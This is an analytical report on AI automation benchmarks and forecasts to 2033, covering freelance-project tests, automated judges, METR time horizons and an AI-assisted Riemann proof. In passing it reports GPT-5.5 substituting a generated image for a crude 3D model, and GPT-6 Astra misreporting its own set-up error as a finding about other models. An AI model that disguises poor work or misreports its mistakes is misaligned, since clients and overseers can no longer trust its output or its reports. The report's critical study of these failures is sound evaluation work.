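Mertens and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech projected high success rates on text-based tasks by 2030. They started with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people in each occupation do. They used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768, or 62.6%. GPT-5 then turned each task into scenarios of about 150 words that included all the necessary information and called for a written answer. The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

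The judges lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation they assessed. Each judge confirmed that a scenario was realistic and representative of the task, then rated answers from five models on a scale from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. The researchers did not tell the judges that AI had written the answers. A 7 meant usable without edits and minimally sufficient, an 8 meant average quality, and a 9 meant superior. After checking for careless and contradictory responses, the researchers discarded about 43% of the data they first collected and gathered replacements.

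The version that Mertens and colleagues published on 21 July 2026 covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

| Quality without edits | Share of answers, all 41 models | Projected success on most text-based tasks by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient or better | 60% | 88–97% |
| Average or better | 50% | 85–96% |
| Superior | 27% | 78–91% |

The middle column understates what the best systems could do, because many of the 41 models were small or already outdated. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate at minimally sufficient quality rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success was only slightly lower on longer tasks, but it varied more by field, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

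The researchers project these rates forward by assuming that the odds of success grow by a constant factor each year. A 60% success rate means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 70% means 2.33 to 1, so the odds grew by at least 56% in those 15 months. At that pace, they would reach about 15 to 1, a 94% success rate, by the end of 2030. Percentages near 100 rise slowly under this assumption, and the researchers do not expect near-perfect results at average quality until about 2035. They call their projections an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may both slow.

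An earlier version of the study, dated March 2026, used just over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings and projected success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029. Moving the July projection back one year, at the pace calculated above, gives about 84% to 96%, so more than tripling the number of ratings hardly changed the forecast. This similarity makes it less likely that the forecast was due to chance in sampling. It doesn't show that the trend continued, because the July version includes no model released after August 2025.

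Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, quotes Mertens's warning that the success rates do not mean "a corresponding share of tasks can or should be automated today". One reason is that the study leaves out more than a third of O*NET's tasks. If AI could do none of those, success on 88% to 97% of the rest would amount to about 55% to 61% of the full list. The real share could be lower, because GPT-4 kept any task on which AI might save a tenth of the worker's time, and much of such a task may involve no writing. O*NET also counts each task once, however many people do it and however often.

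Real tasks also rarely come with all the necessary information in 150 words. Someone has to find the right file, notice that a figure is missing and ask a colleague for it. The scenarios exclude these steps by design, along with any task that requires opening and editing documents.

The study also didn't test whether a model could repeat its success on a task. It has almost exactly five ratings for each of its 12,078 scenarios, so nearly every answer had only one judge. A 70% success rate could mean that a model always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, or that it has a 70% chance of succeeding on each task. The test of desk work proposed earlier requires success in at least four of five attempts, so the first model would pass 70% of the tasks and the second only about 53%.

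### The Remote Labor Index

Answering a self-contained scenario is easier than completing a whole project. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed. The researchers, mainly at the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from elsewhere and removed unsuitable ones. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and includes architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took over 100 hours.

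The AI receives the client's brief and files, and must produce everything the freelancer delivered. Three evaluators compare the two results and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, so it measures expert parity. In October 2025 the best system, an AI agent called Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

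Many of the early failures were obvious. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%, and common faults included videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By July 2026 the faults had become subtler. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows an engagement ring that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 redesigned for a client. It looks far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude, and the Center would not accept it as finished work. Fable 5 still passed 15.8% of the projects, or 16.1% according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

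Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch press report, gives the newest score, which is much higher, from the leaderboard of 10 November 2026.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17.1% |

The July edition of the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, has Fable 5 in first place with 15.8%, but it is too old to confirm the press figure of 41.3% for November. That figure is plausible, since 99 passes out of 240 projects rounds to 41.3%, but a forecaster should check it on the current leaderboard before relying on it. If it is correct, the increase since July is too large to be explained by sampling error, because with 240 projects the margin of error is about five percentage points for the July score and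 six for the November score.

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety concluded that the score was doubling every three months, and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The record doubled about every three months between October 2025 and November 2026, but the recent part of that trend depends on one model, Fable 5.2. Without it, the record would be 21.3%, and the doubling time since July would be about nine months. The trend must also end soon, because one more doubling would bring the score to 83% and a second would take it past 100%.

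The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects both better models and a better set-up. The original limit, according to Scale Labs, was $30 per project. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose higher prices would otherwise have stopped it from finishing many projects. Each system had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and, where necessary, a powerful graphics processor. A second AI agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised the work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. No person helped with the work, and these are reasonable ways to measure what AI can do.

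The larger budgets also affect whether automation would be worth paying for. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each of the 15.8% that passed would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the human work. At a pass rate of 41.3%, the same spending would come to about $360 per passing project. Both figures are upper limits on AI spending, because many projects finished below the cap, but they omit the time a client would spend checking which deliverables were good enough.

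The evaluation procedure is also less certain than it appears. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both fail nearly every project. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex. In the 2025 tests, evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes deciding whether a deliverable passed. That was probably enough to reject an eight-second video but may not be enough to find a structural mistake in an otherwise convincing building plan. Evaluators also knew which version was the freelancer's, which could bias them for or against the AI.

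Only ten of the projects are public, to stop developers from training on the rest. Epoch AI labels the *Remote Labor Index* "Not enough info" in its catalogue of benchmarks.

### The trouble with automated judges

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the evaluators with an AI agent that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted the agent's threshold until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then used the agent on two newer models.

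| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but the size of its scores was off, only for models the researchers had not used for the adjustment. Resetting the threshold for each new model would require new human evaluations, which would defeat the purpose of automating the judging.

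The Center says this is because checking such work takes the same skills as doing it. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a 3D model of a bathroom and produce realistic pictures from it. Its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge can discover this only by opening and examining the 3D file, and current AI agents are bad at using professional software.

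This error can mislead forecasters by making progress look faster than it is. A forecaster who compared the score people gave the older models with the score the automated judge gave Opus 4.8 would see an increase from 3.3% to 18.8%, when the real increase was to 8.3%. The error may shrink as AI gets better at using software, but it could also grow if AI gets better at making poor work look good. Until someone has compared an automated judge with people on the newest models, its scores are useful for ranking systems but not for deciding whether a threshold has been met.

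### GDPval, Epoch's own work and GDPx

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a collection of realistic tasks from a range of occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with industry experts on it, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably even better. Parity here means that judges prefer the AI's work as often as the professional's across all the tasks combined. They may still prefer the professional's work on many individual tasks, and an employer might not know in advance which ones.

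Epoch AI doubts that the result shows how close AI is to automating jobs, because researchers need clean tasks with clear endings to run a test quickly and often. Mazeika and colleagues similarly think that GDPval measures how well AI could help workers with activities that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, but not whether it can complete whole projects. Companies still report GDPval scores when they launch models, but AI could already do the tasks as well as experts in early 2026, so the scores are of little use for tracking later progress.

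The same article describes how Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate some of his own work. He gave AI agents three tasks: rebuilding the web interface of a complicated economic model, writing an article from supplied data, and moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The agents failed all three. They invented footnotes even in the last task, which is mostly tedious copying. Ho thought there was an even chance that AI would manage the interface on its first try by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028, and the article, after two rounds of feedback, by late 2028 or early 2029.

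In *We tried to automate Epoch*, published in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger version of this exercise. They tested six models on work Epoch does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and assessed the output against the criteria they would use for an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the output on every task if an employee had submitted it.

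The missing 35% can include the most important part of the work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set too low a limit on text for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It did not recognise its mistake and reported the failures as a finding about the models. A manager who trusted the report would have drawn the wrong conclusion, however many other criteria it met.

Hong and colleagues also dropped one simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Dropping such tasks is sensible for an organisation that wants to know what AI still cannot do, but it means the score can stay low however much AI improves, as with the success rate on open software faults. A forecaster should therefore record which tasks have left the test as well as the latest score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2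 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models in a later round, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, tried to make a much harder test. Kan, Megalaa and Patel published the first results in *GDPx* (2026) on 2 November, and the best model scored 12%. The test covers 11 fields in which they expect advanced AI to earn the most money, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and law. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. Almost every model scored zero in finance and law.

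The low scores are partly intentional. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that would challenge the leading models, and they say it takes real expertise to make a finance or cybersecurity task that these models solve less than 20% of the time. They built the test with 14 specialised data companies, and they credit recent progress in such tests to start-ups that make practice environments for training AI. If some of the 14 companies also sell such environments to AI developers, they benefit commercially when a test reveals weaknesses that more training could fix. The tasks could still be fair, but this is a good reason for independent experts to review them.

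Safety measures also lowered some of the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have classifiers that block dangerous requests, and these sometimes stopped the models from completing tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment research. A blocked task counts against the model even if the model could have done it. This may be the right way to assess the broad automation claim if the public version has the same classifiers, because customers could not get the work done either, but it is the wrong way to measure the model's capability.

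### Why the results differ

| Test | Work sampled | What the figure measures | Result | Main reason for a high or low figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study, Mertens and colleagues | Written tasks with all the information supplied | Answers usable without edits | Above 70% for leading models in 2025, on 90-minute tasks | Low standard of quality; no files or software to deal with |
| GDPval, as reported by Epoch AI | Well-specified tasks from many occupations | AI's output compared with experts' | Parity by February 2026 | Clean tasks with clear endings |
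| Epoch's own work, Hong and colleagues | Regular tasks at one research organisation | Criteria met, averaged over tasks | 65% in October 2026 | Partial credit; no task fully met the standard |
| Remote Labor Index, Welingelichte Kringen | Complete freelance projects | Projects at least as good as the professional's | 41.3% in November 2026 | High standard, and a single serious fault can fail a project |
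| GDPx, Kan and colleagues | Difficult tasks in 11 lucrative fields | Overall score | 12% in November 2026 | Tasks chosen to be hard; safety filters |

The use of different models in different rows is not the main cause of the spread. GPT-6 Astra by itself met 65% of Epoch's criteria, passed 20.8% of the freelance projects and scored no more than 12% on GDPx, all within a few weeks. It passed none of Epoch's tasks, so the same outputs can score 65% or zero, depending on whether the testers give partial credit.

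Nothing in the table directly tests the broad automation claim. The MIT study covers by far the widest range of occupations and uses a standard close to the claim's, but it gives the AI information that a worker would have to find. The Remote Labor Index requires complete work, so it better tests whether AI can work without human help. Its standard is somewhat higher than the claim needs, since a client may be happy with a logo that is a little worse than the freelancer's if it costs a tenth as much. Epoch's tasks come from a small group of researchers and designers, and GDPx selects difficult tasks, so neither gives an estimate for the whole economy.

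Changes in scores on one test are more useful for updating a forecast than comparisons between tests. A rise from 41% to 70% on the Remote Labor Index, with the same projects, budget and kind of judges, would be real progress on that kind of work. Comparing 65% on Epoch's tasks in October with 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index in November would wrongly suggest a decline.

### What a score of 100% would show

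An AI that passed all 240 freelance projects would have matched one freelancer on each. The freelancers are experienced, averaging 2,341 hours of paid work on Upwork, but the organisers did not choose them for being the best in the world. Passing would therefore show competence across the sampled work without comparing the AI with the best people in each field. The AI could still design worse buildings than a leading architect, for example.

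Higher scores on the same tests would not establish superhuman capability. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index can rate the AI's work as better than the freelancer's, and the top rating in the MIT study is for superior quality. But "superior" in that study means better than an average worker's output, so an AI could earn the rating on every task without approaching the best people in the occupation. GDPx comes closer to the limits of expertise, but solving a hard problem does not show that an AI can solve it better than any specialist could. A forecaster would be overreacting to such results by raising the probability of the superhuman claim as much as that of broad automation.

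Mazeika and colleagues make a stronger argument for why a perfect score would matter. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having merely learned the test, would probably have many of people's general cognitive skills. It could then take over new kinds of work as they appeared, whereas electronic calculators replaced human calculators but could not do the jobs those people moved to. This is a good reason to expect broad ability to extend to new work. But the argument assumes an AI that can do all current remote work, and the researchers acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score on their index might still perform worse than people on work the index leaves out.

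These tests leave out a large part of the work people do. None includes physical tasks such as repairing a boiler or lifting a patient. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that depend on contact with the client, such as tutoring, and work in teams, such as project management. It also excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The MIT study also does not cover negotiations in which each reply depends on the last. No test includes jobs that last for months, during which goals change, people leave and early mistakes have to be found and corrected. The largest freelance projects took somewhat more than 100 hours, which is less than a month of full-time work.

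AI will probably do worse on the desk work that the tests leave out than on the kinds they sample, since long projects and contact with other people depend on memory, judgement and knowing when to ask. How much this matters depends on how many hours people spend on the omitted work. Suppose AI could do 80% of the sampled kinds of desk work and 20% of the rest. If the sampled kinds make up 70% of the hours people spend at computers, AI could do 62% of the total, and the first question proposed earlier would resolve yes if cost and reliability were also acceptable. If they make up only 40%, the same AI could do 44% of the total, which is too little for the question to resolve yes.

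## Testing whether AI exceeds the best humans across fields

A test of the superhuman claim has to compare AI with the best people under fair conditions, in enough fields to support "nearly all". Nobody has run such a test. The evidence so far consists of striking results in single fields, above all mathematics, and a few tests of judgement on which AI still does poorly.

### What a fair contest needs

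In the contest proposed earlier, the AI system competes against teams of leading practitioners on new problems. The judges don't know whose answer they are reading, and the fields are chosen only after the developer has handed over its system. Several of these rules address problems that have already affected real tests.

Whether AI or people do better can depend on how much time and money each gets. METR compared the two on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost them about $2,500 worth of work, a figure it calls very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, while people would have gained about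 4% for the same money at METR's estimated rate. On small budgets the stronger models were better value than people, with a break-even point between zero and $3,300, depending on the model.

The AI might win a contest that lasts an afternoon but lose to human teams in one that lasts a month, so the humans need enough time to do their best work. They also need the same files and reference works as the AI.

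The problems must be new because a system that saw the answers in training may reproduce them without solving the problems. *BYOB*, a newsletter article on benchmarks, describes how OpenAI gave three leading models the ID number of a problem from a well-known coding test, along with a brief hint. Each model reproduced the original programmer's fix, including the variable names and comments. To avoid this, 11 mathematicians launched First Proof in early 2026, a test of ten research problems from their own unpublished work.

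First Proof also shows how scarce judges can be. In some of its fields, only a few dozen people in the world may be expert enough to assess an answer, and anyone who joins the human team cannot also judge. Hiding the names may not keep the judging blind, since AI prose is often easy to recognise. An editor could first put both answers into the same format, but this would not work in a field like fiction, where judges assess the prose itself.

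The developer must also settle on one version of the system before the test begins. After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it revised several of the scores it had published. Live Science reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed the changes to "benchmaxxing", rerunning a test with slightly different prompts, software or amounts of computing in search of the highest score. If each version of a system has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, a developer who tries ten versions has about a 40% chance that at least one passes.

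### Why the weakest fields decide

An AI can have a higher average score than the best humans and still lose to them in some fields. Suppose the best human team scores 100 in each of 20 fields, and an AI scores 150 in 16 of them and 60 in the other four. The AI's average is 132, but it loses in a fifth of the fields. Raising its mathematics score from 150 to 300 would increase the average further, but it would still lose in the same four fields.

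Real systems are this uneven even within one line of work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents completed research tasks without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. The differences between fields can be larger still. In a January note, METR (2026) found that AI could handle tasks of similar length in mathematics and software, but only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter when it had to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

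If AI has a 90% chance of exceeding the best humans in each of 20 fields, and the results are independent, the chance that it exceeds them in all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. For that chance to reach 50%, AI would need a 96.6% chance in each field.

The superhuman claim covers "nearly all" fields, so it allows a few losses. If 18 wins out of 20 are enough, the probability rises from 12% to 68%. A forecaster who is 90% confident about each field could therefore reasonably give either number, depending on how many exceptions the resolution criteria permit.

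The fields are not independent, because the same system competes in all of them and an improvement such as better memory would help in almost every one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI becomes generally strong by 2033. If it does, it has a 99% chance of winning in any given field. If it doesn't, that chance is 54%. The overall probability of winning in any given field is still 90%, but the probability of winning in all of them is much higher than if the fields were independent.

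| How the fields are related | Wins all 20 | Wins at least 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 90% each | 12% | 68% |
| Partly correlated, as in the example | 65% | 80% |
| Perfectly correlated | 90% | 90% |

Correlation also changes how much a forecaster learns from one result. In the partly correlated example, a win in one field raises the probability that AI is generally strong from 80% to 88%. A loss cuts it to 8%, because a generally strong system would hardly ever lose. Forecasters should therefore pay most attention to the fields where AI seems weakest.

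AI's results can also be correlated within groups of similar fields. Beating the best humans in three fields where a computer can check the answers is only slightly better evidence about history or diplomacy than beating them in one such field.

### Mathematics

AI's strongest results are in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) puts the best score at about 5% when the tier was launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% by OpenAI's count on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A near-perfect score shows that AI can solve very hard problems that somebody has already solved. The problems come from different specialities, so probably no single mathematician could solve them all, but the benchmark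 doesn't compare AI with a team of specialists.

Open problems have no such ceiling. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), they include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one special class of objects. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so the number of correct new results could be lower than 722.

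Any list of successes also leaves out the failures. A model that could solve only 1% of open problems would still produce 50 proofs if its developer tried 5,000. To measure ability, researchers should list open problems in advance, give each model the same budget for each one, and count every failure. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt has ever succeeded shows only whether AI can solve it at all. That score can never fall, and it will rise as people make more attempts even if the models stay the same.

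The most important result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly one half, which would reveal a great deal about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct a day later.

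They had to check that each step followed from the last and that the code proved the right statement. Lean's kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects proofs, does the first check automatically. Several independent checkers also accepted the proof, in case the kernel had a flaw. The second check was needed because a flawless proof of an easier theorem would pass every mechanical check. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the statement exactly matched Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

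According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian press report, the completed checks of the proof had found no errors by 22 November, and two more were still running. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing reflects procedure rather than doubt about the proof.

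The result is very strong evidence about proving theorems, but it was not a fair contest between Claude and human mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge said he had steered the work towards a promising approach, while the superhuman claim excludes human help. He also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", so he was probably not doing most of the work by then. No group of human mathematicians had the same resources and a deadline. Many experts had spent little time on the hypothesis because they saw no clear way to attack it, so the 167 years without a human proof are a weaker comparison than they seem.

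Even with those reservations, it would be hard to bet on five leading mathematicians against the best current AI in a two-week contest to prove formal theorems. Such a contest would cover only part of mathematics, which also involves choosing questions, building theories and explaining them to other people. Alpöge admitted that he presented the argument before mastering the surrounding mathematics, which came to more than 250,000 pages of work with AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines. Mathematicians still have to work out the ideas in it, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted a guide to the methods.

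### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This comes closer to testing the superhuman claim than a benchmark score does, because the comparison group was chosen for its skill and a donation does not depend on a judge's taste.

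However, debate champions may not be the best persuaders. They train to win over an audience or panel under formal rules, whereas a good salesperson or negotiator learns to deal with one person at a time. The study also covers a single encounter, which is only part of what a diplomat or trial lawyer does.

Persuasion doesn't fit well with the view that AI excels only at tasks with right or wrong answers. No computer can verify that an appeal to someone's conscience is a good one, but whether the person gives money is quick to measure, and a developer could in principle train a system on that result. The speed of the feedback may matter more than whether the task has a correct answer.

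### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of set-up

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, can depend heavily on the software around a model. The test places an AI system in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions and measures how efficiently the system learns to solve them. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%.

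In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher score came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. Both scores were published on the same day, and the gap between them comes from the harness rather than from improvement over time.

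With the first harness, the standard one, Astra was clearly worse than people. Live Science reports that with the second, Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels in the foundation's tests and took about half as many actions per level as human solvers, which would make it considerably better than people. The standard harness is the right choice for comparing different companies' models. The second is more relevant to the superhuman claim, because that claim is about what an AI system can do, and the system includes its memory software, just as people can remember what they did a few minutes ago. But the developer should have to hand over that software along with the model and use it in every field, since a harness tuned to one kind of puzzle may be useless for drafting a treaty.

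The human solvers are also the wrong comparison group for a test of superhuman capability, because the foundation did not recruit them for being the world's best puzzle-solvers.

### Tests of judgement

METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete and adds tests of work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests.

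In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers, who design evaluations professionally, scored them. They considered none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how the result might mislead, and a designer may not find out for months whether the choice was right.

In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR had used a similar exercise in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release. That exercise, which METR (2026) calls Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, is based on a collection of arguments that people have rated, and the November test probably uses the same collection. Agreement with human ratings is an imperfect measure of good philosophy, because an AI with better judgment than the raters would lose points for disagreeing with them. A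 test of this kind could therefore never establish superhuman ability, but it can still reveal a weakness, since better judgment is unlikely to explain the low scores of today's models.

The evaluation test also showed progress. METR rated the designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Given the finding that none was useful, the bar is probably something less than usefulness, such as a coherent and workable plan. If so, the models went from bad designs to passable ones in a year, but remain well short of what METR's best researchers produce.

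Kirgis and colleagues had found a similar division in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, had much the same outcome, so the problem was probably not specific to Claude.

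Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge a study harshly if they would have done it differently. Companies have also released stronger models since July. Still, the verdicts are consistent with the view of the NanoGPT speedrun's maintainer, who estimated that the project could in principle adopt about 70% of the AI models' ideas but found many of them unoriginal.

None of these tests compared AI with the best people in the world, but a forecaster can still use them to rule out superhuman ability today in the areas they cover. For example, a system that falls short of METR's ordinary standard for an evaluation cannot yet beat the leading specialists at designing one.

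### Two readings of the gap

AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that it failed to design a useful evaluation. Forecasters disagree about what this means for 2033.

One reading is that AI judgement improves as checkable skills do, but a year or two later. Its supporters can cite METR's finding that evaluation designs rose from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year. They can also cite real work inside OpenAI, where agents' success on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. A plausible mechanism is that an AI that has learned to keep track of a long proof and notice its own mistakes can use both abilities when it plans an experiment. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 also went from about 5% to 98% in 14 months, so a poor result today is weak evidence that results will still be poor in 2033.

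The other reading is that training on checkable results does not transfer to work that is hard to check. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever produced the successful ones. This works best when a computer can check an answer within seconds. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined and may take years to appear. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued in May that the recent gains were not evidence of a step towards broad superintelligence. He said they owed much to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking, which probably work best on things like coding. The Riemann proof fits his account rather well, since Lean checked every line of it.

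Two observations by Mowshowitz also suggest that better reasoning does not improve every other ability. He calls AI remarkably bad at writing, even though companies have every reason to want progress there. In December, in *AI #197*, he judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but a step backwards in many forms of usefulness. These are one experienced user's impressions, not measurements.

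Sceptics of AI progress also explain why benchmarks give a different impression. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the self-contained tasks in most benchmarks are also easy to verify. Naam calls this a selection bias. If so, published scores overstate overall progress because they come mostly from tasks on which AI improves fastest.

Some of the evidence fits neither reading neatly. OpenAI's agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, far less often than at monitoring training runs, even though a programmer can test such code by running it. Difficulty in checking results is evidently not the only thing that makes work hard for AI. The persuasion study is a problem for the simple form of the second reading, because AI did best there at something that no computer can grade.

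Given the past year's improvement, judgement will probably improve at least somewhat. But that improvement is much weaker evidence against a milder version of the second reading, in which judgement improves only where companies can pay experts to rate practice work. In that case, AI might well learn to design evaluations and edit reports by 2033, because experts can rate such work in an afternoon. It would remain weaker than the best people at tasks like setting a ten-year research programme or negotiating a peace settlement, where nobody can supply thousands of rated examples. Whether that would make the superhuman claim false depends on how many of the 100 fields require excelling at such tasks.

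### A result that would tell them apart

Better scores on METR's existing tests could mean either that AI's general judgement is catching up or that companies have trained their models on the skills being tested. If models get better at designing evaluations in 2027, for example, either could be the cause. Improvement at judgement tasks that no developer has trained models on would be stronger evidence of general judgement.

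An independent group could choose 20 kinds of judgement task for which nobody sells training material, and keep the list secret. Each year it would commission five new problems of each kind, pay strong human teams to answer them, and have judges compare those answers with the best AI's without knowing which was which. It would also run a matching set of 100 problems with checkable answers. If AI's judgement is only lagging behind its performance on checkable problems, its win rate on the secret tasks should catch up in a year or two. If training doesn't transfer to the secret tasks, AI's win rate on them will hardly change while its win rate on the checkable problems keeps rising.

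Suppose the AI's win rate on the judgement tasks starts at 20%, and its chance of exceeding 50% by the end of 2028 is 60% if judgement lags and 10% if training does not transfer. A forecaster who began by considering the two readings equally likely should raise the probability that judgement lags to 86% if the win rate passes 50% by then, and lower it to 31% if it doesn't. Lagging judgement remains plausible in that case because the lag might be longer than two years.

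Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. One reason is the size of the test. With 100 problems a year, the margin of error on the win rate is eight to ten percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 50% would be clear, but a rise from 20% to 27% could easily be chance.

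## Extending task-length trends to 2033

Tests of judgement are too new to show a trend, so forecasts for 2033 usually start from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's series goes back to models from 2019, and time horizons have grown steadily enough that extending the trend seems natural. Whether a seven-year extension is meaningful depends on how METR calculates time horizons and whether longer tasks are harder for AI.

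### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks, nearly all from software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from a list of four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

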